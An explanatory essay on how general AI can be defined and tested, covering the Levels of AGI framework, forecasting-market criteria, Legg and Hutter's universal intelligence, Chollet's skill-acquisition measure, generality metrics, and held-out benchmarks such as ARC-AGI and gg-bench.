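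A list of ten abilities still has to be turned into a list of tasks, which has no natural end. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", addresses this directly. It rates systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "exceptional" (the 99th) to "superhuman". Generality is either narrow or general. Deep Blue, for example, is exceptional but narrow. A "competent AGI" would match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

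Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks these are. They write that it is "impossible to enumerate the full set of tasks" that a sufficiently general intelligence could do, and they call for a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks. They also don't set a pass mark, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent but not consistent at everything.

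Examiners can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. To show that it has, they must keep adding tasks until the failures that might remain are too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. This asymmetry seems about right, since no finite list can prove general competence. Morris and colleagues discuss, for example, five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. They say that a system that fails some of these may well not be an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would be enough.

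A living benchmark makes results harder to compare over time. A system that passed the 2026 version has not faced the tasks that examiners add in 2028, so a pass in 2026 doesn't mean the same thing as a pass in 2028. Somebody also has to decide which new tasks are fair, and the companies whose systems are being tested have a stake in that decision.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property. They propose five levels, from an agent that has mastered one game but can't transfer its skill even to closely related areas, up to one that can do every human cognitive task. Having more levels makes each classification less consequential, but it also creates more boundaries to argue about.

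### Wording with something at stake

People who have bet on when general AI will arrive, or signed a contract that depends on it, need a definition they can use to decide whether it has arrived. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions about the arrival date, one of which sets a lower bar ("weakly general"). In July 2026 the median forecasts were September 2027 for the lower bar and November 2030 for the higher one.

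Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for the harder question. A system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it and can send it images and audio as well as text;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions, when equipped with suitable robotic hardware;
- average 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
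- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A developer could clearly build a separate solver for at least the last three. The question therefore requires "a single unified software system", defined as one integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car. This is meant to exclude something "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one requirement.

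This is clever drafting, because it tests for integration through behaviour, so nobody has to inspect the code. But a language model could read the log of a separate assembly program and describe the work in the first person, and a judge might find it hard to tell. The Turing test could also wrongly fail a very capable system, because a judge could unmask it by asking for something that its makers have trained it to refuse.

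The question can also close without a test. It accepts a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by a system's developers that it meets the criteria, or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. Accepting the developers' statement is easier than running a test, but it relies on people who would gain from the announcement. The wording could also let through a system that many would not call general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to create truly new capabilities for itself, might meet the question's criteria. That market stood at 76% for "too weak", but it had only seven traders, so the figure is weak evidence.

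The easier question shows why the single-system clause matters. It requires one system to pass a weaker Turing test and a test of common sense using ambiguous pronouns, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and explore every room in the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* relays a post by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, saying that AI had reportedly met the first three requirements. GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the game. Without the clause, somebody could have combined these results from different models. A later model could probably meet all three requirements, but somebody would have to show that and get the same system to play the game. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against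 it, citing the game and the "unified system" requirement.

Contracts can avoid arguments about ability by using a number that accountants can check. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a December 2024 press report about an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, signed in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is over-constrained in an unusual way, because it replaces ability with commercial results. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions without being intelligent. A generally competent system could also fail to meet the definition if its owner gave it away or a law kept it off the market. The wording still leaves room for dispute, because a system that "can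 generate" profits need not have done so yet.

OpenAI's public definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is closer to the ordinary idea of breadth. Morris and colleagues like that it concerns what a system can do rather than how. But they point out that some abilities have no clear price, and that a system may be capable of valuable work nobody has yet let it do.

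Single financial targets are also easy to hit by luck. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. A program that staked everything on one fair bet with a $1 million payout would succeed one time in ten, so if ten companies entered such programs, one would pass on average.

### Adding clauses to a definition

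Protective clauses are easiest to understand when added one at a time. Suppose a foundation offers a prize for the first generally competent machine, which it defines as a system that "makes coffee, summarises a film and assembles furniture". A company could enter a vending machine, a chatbot and a factory robot as a single system and claim the prize.

**"One system must do all three."** This clause excludes a bundle of unrelated products. It does not clearly exclude a router, since a program that controls three solvers is a single system in the everyday sense. The foundation could ban specialised sub-systems, but that would fail a capable machine whose language model leaves arm movement to a separate control program. Burnell and colleagues observe that the human brain has specialised modules too. The foundation could also copy the Metaculus approach and require the machine to discuss the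 bookcase while building it. That would exclude a simple router whose furniture program can't exchange information with its chatbot, but it would also fail a machine that was excellent at all three jobs but couldn't speak.

**"Its developers must not have trained or programmed it for these tasks."** A company might now enter one neural network trained only on thousands of hours of coffee-making, film summaries and flat-pack assembly. The second clause removes this false pass, but it creates much worse false fails than the first clause does. Read strictly, it would exclude any adult whose parents had shown them how to use a kettle. It would also exclude nearly every language model, since the training text will certainly include film summaries and probably instructions for making coffee. The clause is also hard to enforce, because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

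A limit on preparation works better than a ban. The easier Metaculus question lets a system train on fewer than ten SAT exams and use the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The foundation could allow, for example, ten hours of practice in kitchens. A machine that needs only ten hours shows some ability to learn, although the examiners still have to trust the developer's records.

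**"It must also do ten ordinary household tasks that the examiners will choose on the day."** A network that has mastered only coffee, films and furniture now fails, whatever its developers say about its training, and so does the router with three solvers. The new false fail comes from bad luck in the draw. If a system can do 95% of ordinary tasks, the examiners pick ten at random, and success on each is independent, the system does all ten only about 60% of the time. The foundation would therefore reject a very capable machine about four times in ten.

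Allowing one failure raises the capable system's chance of passing to about 91%. A mediocre system that can do half of all ordinary tasks would pass about 0.1% of the time under the strict rule and 1% under the lenient one. In this example, tolerating one failure greatly reduces false fails and hardly increases false passes. Morris and colleagues had good reason to expect a pass mark below 100%. Random draws can't fix unfair tasks, however. A machine that can't smell might fail to notice that the milk was off, and the foundation would have to decide beforehand whether that counts.

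**"A panel may refuse the prize to a system that meets the wording without showing general competence."** The foundation cannot list every forbidden shortcut in advance, so this clause lets the panel reject tricks that the drafter did not foresee. For example, a machine might "make" coffee by ordering it from a café, summarise the film by copying a review, and hire a neighbour to build the bookcase.

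But a resourceful person would sometimes order from a café. A panel with a narrow idea of competence could reject a machine for being resourceful. Once the members know how a machine works, they may also decide that its success never showed real competence. Giving the panel discretion also brings back the disagreements between examiners that the list was meant to prevent.

The ban on task-specific training excludes many capable systems. It is also largely unnecessary if the examiners bring enough new tasks, because developers can't train for tasks they don't know about. The single-system clause is worth keeping, since a company could otherwise use a different system for each task. The examiners' discretion is most useful when limited to rejecting obvious tricks, with written reasons.

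By this stage, if the foundation deleted the three original tasks (coffee, films and furniture) from the rules, the ten unseen tasks would still distinguish a competent machine from a narrow one almost as well. This is a reason to consider definitions, such as Chollet's, that name no particular tasks.

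## Definitions that name no particular tasks

A definition without a list of tasks has to state in general terms which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. One proposal counts every task that a computer could set and gives the simplest ones the most weight. Another scores how efficiently a system learns new tasks, rather than how well it eventually does them. A third is based on whether a system can do nearly every task up to some level of difficulty, or only scattered ones. All three are mathematical, and each has a different weakness.

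### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess. An agent that always guesses one head does well if the coins are fair, but a smarter agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

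The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. μ is any one of them.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. This is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has a high K.

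Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and makes the next number 58.

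Suppose only three environments exist, with K values of 3, 5 and 10. Their weights are 0.125, about 0.031 and about 0.001. An agent that gets full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.125. An agent that gets full reward in the other two and nothing in the simplest scores about 0.032. The first agent scores almost four times as high, although it has mastered one environment and the second has mastered two.

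This weighting sensibly gives Deep Blue a low score. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue would collect little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten.

The weighting is less useful for measuring everyday competence. A program that described a kitchen, with its physics and a child asking for help with homework, would be far longer than ten bits, so the kitchen would have almost no effect on the score. An agent that did well there would probably also do well in many simpler environments, but its score would come from those. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling signals from the human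 senses.

The formula also implies a finite list, because its weights add up to no more than 1 and some finite set of environments therefore carries nearly all of the available score. A large enough table of actions for just those environments would come close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of consequence. In reply to Block's lookup-table argument, they say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it succeeds across a huge range of environments. That seems a fair answer here, because the list would be extremely long and a table covering it would have the breadth they ask for.

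Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K would require trying programs in order of length, but some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them. Finding a 500-bit program that produces the right description proves only that K is at most 500, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually produce it too. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". Approximations can approach the true value, but nobody can tell how close they are.

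K also depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine can lengthen the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. That limit still allows large changes in the weights, since a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Suppose that another machine has most of the third environment built in, so that its K falls from 10 to 2, while the first environment's K rises from 3 to 6. The agent that mastered only the first environment now scores about 0.016 and the other agent scores about 0.281, which reverses the ranking. Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can change like this. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but they had found no elegant way to choose the machine.

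The appeal to Occam's razor is also questionable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about making decisions when data are missing, supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects this reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter illustrate the principle with a game. A man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes, not knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says it in that round. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive. The story supports giving credit for sensible choices even when they turn out badly, but it doesn't show that competence matters most in simple environments.

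### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet objects to measuring every agent on one absolute scale. He thinks human minds, like human bodies, are general only within limits. People can swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they would die on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules a program could follow at finding the longest one. He would therefore measure general intelligence over the range of tasks that matter to people.

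Chollet also argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it by writing in knowledge by hand, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by using huge amounts of data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game with a good move for each, then handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. It could play well at any game for which its developer can generate unlimited examples, yet it would hardly generalise. Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

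Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- **Value** is how much the examiner cares about the task, and **skill** is the level that the system reaches.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contained before training. Here, "the solution" means the shortest program that does the task well enough.
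- **Experience** is the amount of relevant new information that the system receives in training, on the same scale.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that the system must still work out, because neither its starting state nor the simplest program that did perfectly in training supplies it.

The full formula averages over all tasks in the chosen range and over the different courses of training a system might go through. If the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works in the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing.

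Suppose that two programs learn an unfamiliar card game and both reach a skill of 0.9. The game has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and each program starts with priors of 0.1. The first program needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.35. The second needs experience of 1.1, so it scores 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1), or 0.45. (Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information several times, and Chollet counts it each time.) A leaderboard based on skill would show a tie, but the first program scores three times as high on Chollet's measure because the second needed nearly four times as much experience.

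Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. Machine learning researchers usually check whether a system can handle examples it hasn't seen, which he calls *system-centric generalisation*. This check ignores what the developer knew. *Developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered, which treats the developer as part of the system. In the 1960s, for example, a researcher named Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. A fresh puzzle would be new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to solve puzzles of that kind.

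New levels of a familiar video game have the same flaw. The developers know the game and can often run the software that generates its levels, so Chollet would use a related game that they don't know about. The definition of general competence also requires tasks that the developers don't know about.

Chollet's formula also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. He concedes that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, setting the same skill threshold for all of them and seeing which reaches it with the least experience. This method is hard to apply to language models, because it is difficult to tell how much of a solution a model already had from its training text.

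#### Does it only measure skill at puzzles?

A test meant to measure learning efficiency can end up measuring only skill at one kind of puzzle. The first two versions of Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2), use puzzles made of coloured grids. When he introduced the test, he acknowledged, among other weaknesses, that he had not measured how much generalisation the puzzles required or shown that success on them predicted success at anything else.

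Dhar and colleagues compared language models' scores on both versions with their standing on LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily the ones users preferred. The puzzle scores also did not track results in question answering, picking out names and other details from text, or coding. Dhar and colleagues conclude that tests like this are poor predictors of general-purpose competence.

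Their evidence isn't quite conclusive. Users may prefer a model for its tone, and a model can answer many ordinary questions from what it learned in training, so a good test of learning ability should disagree with such measures to some extent. But the comparison suggests that nobody should treat a puzzle score alone as a measure of breadth.

A defender can reply that this fault in the test does not undermine the definition. Chollet suggests another test that would fit the definition. Examiners would take a system trained on one game, such as Dota 2, measure how much practice it needed to reach a set standard at other games of the same genre, and repeat this with many different starting games. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) proposes a "g-index", which combines performance, generalisation difficulty and the amount of training data over a range of real-world tasks.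 ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, replaces the static puzzles with interactive games.

#### What about a system that already knows how?

The definition may also undervalue a system that can already do nearly everything. Chollet says that a system able to do well from the start would score poorly. For example, a robot might leave the factory able to do almost any chore in any home. For a typical chore, it might have priors of 0.98, need no experience and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.02. With perfect skill it would score about 0.02, compared with 1.35 for the better of the two card players, even though most householders would rather have the robot.

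Chollet answers that he is measuring intelligence, not usefulness. He accepts that skill is the right measure when the only aim is to do a particular task. But if the robot's engineers foresaw every chore, he would credit the intelligence to them, as he does with Deep Blue's programmers.

Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child, who learns quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more things now. They think disagreement over this question is mostly about how long a system should have to learn before anyone judges it. Their own measure gives some credit for both current ability and fast learning, because an agent collects more reward if it starts out well or improves fast.

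Chollet's answer is only half convincing when applied to general competence. If the robot also coped with chores its engineers had never considered, it would be generally competent by any ordinary standard, however little it had to learn. Examiners could check this with unseen tasks, like those in the foundation's prize rules, and report both how well the robot did and how much practice it needed.

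### Even performance up to a given difficulty

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) argue in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that a system's generality depends on which problems it fails. A system that fails only the hardest problems has probably reached the limit of its capacity, while failures on easy ones suggest that it has specialised. Their example is a pocket calculator, which people regard as general for multiplication even though it can't multiply numbers that are too long for it. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would seem oddly specialised.

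Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, express this idea with two numbers, *capability* and *generality*. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system completes. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the graph of ψ(h). Generality is 1 divided by the *spread*, √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the area under the graph of h × ψ(h), so successes on harder tasks add more to M.

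Suppose that tasks range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10 and that three systems each complete half of them.

| What the system completes | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Every task above difficulty 5, none below | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

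An average score would not distinguish these three systems. But an owner could trust the first with any simple job, while the second would fail half of even the simplest jobs. The third is an exaggerated version of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing besides play chess.

Generality doesn't show how capable a system is. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo point out that a system that is perfect up to difficulty 2 is just as general as one that is perfect up to difficulty 5, although the second can do everything the first can and more. A test therefore has to report both generality and capability. One attraction of this approach is that an assistant would count as general if it could do all simple things, even if it could do nothing harder. The ten-year-old who can make coffee and lay the table is competent in much the same way.

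The measure can detect narrow solutions. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to results from the C-Test, in which the test-taker completes series of letters such as a, d, g, j (the next is m). The difficulty of each series was based on a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also takes account of a program's running time. Forty-eight people and 12 programs had taken the test. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed their kind of pattern but failed simple ones that followed a different kind. The measure detected this narrowness without anyone first sorting the series into types. On another benchmark, though, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

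The weak point is the measure of difficulty. In a study of 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the more capable programs tended to be less general under one measure of difficulty (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general under another (0.11). Even a natural-looking measure can miss what makes a task hard. When ten rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had already met, most of the rats' success hardly depended on the number of smells to remember, which was the obvious measure of difficulty and went up to about 70.

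Everyday tasks would be harder still to rank. Most adults find championship chess far more difficult than clearing a table, but engineers may find it harder to build a machine that clears tables than one that plays chess at that level. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow examiners to estimate difficulty from how other systems perform when nothing better is available. If every existing robot failed at kitchen work, examiners using this method would rate kitchen work as very difficult, and a robot's failure there would look like an ordinary limit of capability instead of a gap in its general competence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from the task itself where possible. This avoids the problem, but someone has to find a suitable property of the task.

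The result also depends on which tasks the examiners include. A perfect result on letter series, for example, would reveal little about kitchens.

### Every definition needs a sample of tasks

The choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) grouped definitions into five families by what they measure: task performance, the replacement of human labour, levels of capability, a psychological profile, or efficiency in acquiring skills. A sixth position is to decline to give a yes-or-no answer.

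Aguilera Briones then tested these families of definitions on the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the performance definitions, but not under those based on capability levels, psychological profiles or skill acquisition. It couldn't be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer models. The more durable finding is that the definitions measure different quantities, so better evidence about a system won't necessarily make them agree.

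Whichever definition examiners adopt, they still have to pick tasks. Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, using each as an environment and weighting the agent's results by the length of the program. Examiners could also work through the programs in order, starting with the shortest, but they would then have to reset the agent each time so that it couldn't learn the order. Either way, a definition that covers infinitely many environments becomes a test on a finite number of them. Dhar and colleagues, who would drop the notion of intelligence and measure only generality, still need a "diverse and representative sample of tasks".

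A definition that nobody can test in full is still useful, and Legg and Hutter explain why by comparing it with randomness. Roughly, a sequence is random if it has no pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, so people run a set of statistical tests. If they defined "random" as "passes these tests", somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would be random by definition. Because the definition is separate from the tests, they can say that the tests missed a pattern and add another test. Similarly, if a router passed a foundation's ten household tasks, examiners whose definition of general competence didn't depend on those tasks could call the result a false pass and set more tasks.

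The source of those tasks matters as much as their number. A program could generate an endless supply of letter series, but Chollet warns that a developer who worked out how such a program generates its tasks could solve all of them. He therefore wanted people to write most of the tasks for his test by hand, although this takes a lot of work and limits the supply.

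## Tasks that developers have not seen

Developers don't see held-out tasks before the test, so they can't store the answers in advance. They can still prepare for the kind of question they expect, and much of the disagreement about recent results is over how much such preparation can improve a system's performance.

### How a held-out test works

Chollet's grid-puzzle test, ARC-AGI, shows the procedure well. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs a yearly contest on it through Kaggle. The contest for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, works like this:

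1. People write the puzzles by hand, and the foundation checks that ordinary testers can solve them.
2. The foundation publishes some of the puzzles with their answers and hides the rest.
3. Developers use the published puzzles to build a program. They upload the program itself, not a list of answers.
4. Kaggle runs the program on the hidden puzzles, on fixed hardware and without internet access.
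5. The program may give two answers to each question. Scoring software compares them with the stored answer, and the developers receive a single number.

The ban on internet access prevents a program from sending the puzzles to its developers. The hardware limit keeps developers from buying a better score with more computing power. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), one run covers 240 hidden puzzles on four graphics processors in at most 12 hours. In that time, a mid-sized open language model could write about 21 million tokens (pieces of words), or about 62,000 per question, which is enough for one long attempt at each question but not two.

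Every run reveals some information about the hidden tasks, even if it returns only a score. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a similar contest for programs that repair software. Each team may enter once a day, and a public leaderboard shows what share of 58 hidden tasks its program solved. A score from 0 to 58 contains less than six bits of information, too little to reconstruct the tasks. But scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. A team that entered the same program every day for a month could expect its best score to be about three tasks above its average. If the team instead made a small change each day and kept whatever scored well, it would gradually fit its program to those 58 tasks and to random variation in the scores.

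ARC-AGI-2 deals with this by having more than one hidden set:

| Set | Puzzles | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 120 | The foundation, and companies whose models it tests |
| Private | 120 | The foundation only |

During the contest, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains, the leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private set. The private set decides the winners at the end. A program that has become fitted to the semi-private puzzles gains nothing from this on the private ones. (The "public leaderboard" therefore shows results on hidden puzzles, which is easy to confuse with results on the public evaluation set.)

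The semi-private set exists because AI companies don't hand over their best models to run offline, so the foundation has to test them by sending the puzzles to the companies' servers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) accept in *ARC Prize 2025* that this carries some risk of leakage. Guarding against leakage can also change the result. Land (2026) reports in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that a rule against companies retaining the data lowered one solver's accuracy, apparently because the rule restricted the solver's code-running tools.

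Secrecy also means outsiders have to trust whoever holds the tasks, since they can't check the hidden puzzles for mistakes or confirm the scores themselves. ARC Prize set up a panel of independent academics to audit its testing of commercial models. In the same announcement, it named five AI laboratories as new sponsors of its next test. The sponsorship is a good reason to have the panel, though it isn't evidence of favouritism. The human testers could have leaked puzzles too. According to AI Engineer's notes on a conference talk by ARC Prize's Gregory Kamradt, the team protected the material by testing more than 400 people in person in San Diego, on rented computers.

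### New items and new kinds of task

Hidden tasks may still be of a kind that developers know well, as with the geometric puzzles that Evans wrote ANALOGY to solve. The table shows how three sorts of system would do on published tasks and on hidden tasks of known and unknown kinds:

| System | Published tasks | Hidden tasks of a known kind | Hidden tasks of an unknown kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Passes | Fails | Fails |
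| Tuned to the kind of task | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Generally competent | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Keeping test items secret only exposes systems that have stored the answers. If examiners draw 120 puzzles at random from a large pool, a system's score on them will usually be within five to nine points of its score on the whole pool. But the sample contains no information about tasks outside the pool, even if the examiners keep it secret.

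A kind of task can be more or less new. A crossword in a foreign language is fairly new to someone who does English ones, and a cryptic crossword may be newer still. Each ARC puzzle follows a rule that no other puzzle in the set uses, but all of them use coloured squares on a grid. Whether people see each puzzle as a new problem depends on whether they focus on the rule or the grid.

### Unfamiliar video games

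Video games are an obvious source of unfamiliar tasks because they take few resources to run, keep score automatically and vary widely. In 2012, Adams and colleagues proposed *general video-game learning* as one of their tests. An agent would see the screen, hear the sound and work the controller, as a person does, with no access to the game's internal code. It would have to learn each game by playing it, including some games that its developers had not known about.

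The General Video Game AI competition, which games researchers started in 2014, put a simpler version into practice. Its organisers wrote small arcade-style games in a description language that specified the objects on screen and what happened when they collided. Entrants practised on a published set of games. The organisers then ran the entrants' programs on hidden games, giving each program about 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

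In the main track, programs also received a simulator that let them try out moves before making them. They could therefore play an unfamiliar game by searching through possible sequences of moves, without learning anything lasting. The first winner won roughly half of its games this way. Some later winners checked whether a game involved chance and chose a search method accordingly, which is a small version of the router. When the organisers added a track without the simulator in 2017, the entries did little better than random play. The search methods had worked across games written in that language, but they depended on being given a simulator.

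Writing games by hand takes time, and developers get to know them. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had a language model write them instead. Their benchmark, gg-bench, relies on the observation that a model can invent a game that it can't play well. They built it in four steps:

1. OpenAI's o1 wrote rulebooks for 1,000 two-player games and then wrote code for each.
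2. For every game, a learning program played against itself for a million moves. The researchers saved copies of it at four stages of training.
3. They discarded games that crashed, never ended or needed too much computing. They also played the saved copies against one another and dropped any game in which no copy beat another more than 80% of the time.
4. In the 126 games that remained, they took the most unequal pair of copies and made the loser the opponent for language models.

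The last step ensures that every opponent can be beaten, since the stronger copies won 91% of their matches on average. It also shows that a simple learning program can find a narrow solution to each game with enough practice. The language models played each game 30 times with no prior practice, and received the rules, the state of the board and a list of legal moves.

GPT-4o won 8.9% of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5%. Models that reason at length before answering did far better: o3-mini won 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. All of these models are old as of December 2026, so the scores mainly show that the test could distinguish between models that had never seen the games.

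Generating the 1,000 games cost $1,162, or about $9 for each one that survived filtering, whereas testing o1 on them cost $2,547. If the games leak, examiners can cheaply produce more. But automatic checks favour games that are easy to program. After filtering, number games rose from 20.3% of the collection to 36.7%, and combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%.

A more serious worry is that a language model invents games by recombining those it has read about. Verma and colleagues checked their collection with software that detects copied code. The typical game's closest match in the collection scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.72 for a sample of plagiarised programs. This shows that the games differ from one another, but they could still resemble games in the training text.

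At least one of the games is not new. In "Isolation", players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and the last player able to move wins. Mathematicians have long known this game as a form of Dawson's chess, a puzzle from the 1930s. The first player can win by taking the middle square and then mirroring every move. A model that had read about such games could play this one well without working anything out. o1 may also have had an advantage in games it invented, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is well within the margin of error.

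### The grid puzzles

ARC-AGI relies instead on human authors, who try to make every puzzle different from the rest. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. A single rule turns the left-hand grid of each pair into the right-hand one. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed green outline with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

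The puzzles assume only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and the difference between inside and outside, which children typically have before age four. They require no language or factual knowledge, so they compare people and machines more fairly than an exam would.

People find the puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the original version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them solved. The claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles is therefore about the group. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed to solve could still qualify, so a single person would probably score less than 100%.

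ARC-AGI-1 was very hard for machines for years. In the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, no entry based on deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) scored above 1%. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, reports that language models grew more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score reached only about 34%. A new method then raised the best score quickly. A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest with 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but was ineligible because it did not publish its code. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with far more computing.

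The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. It removed puzzles that a program could solve by brute force, and most of the new puzzles combined two or more rules. Scores fell sharply. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, and the winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set. The second-place team scored 16.53%, and MindsAI, in third, scored 12.64%.

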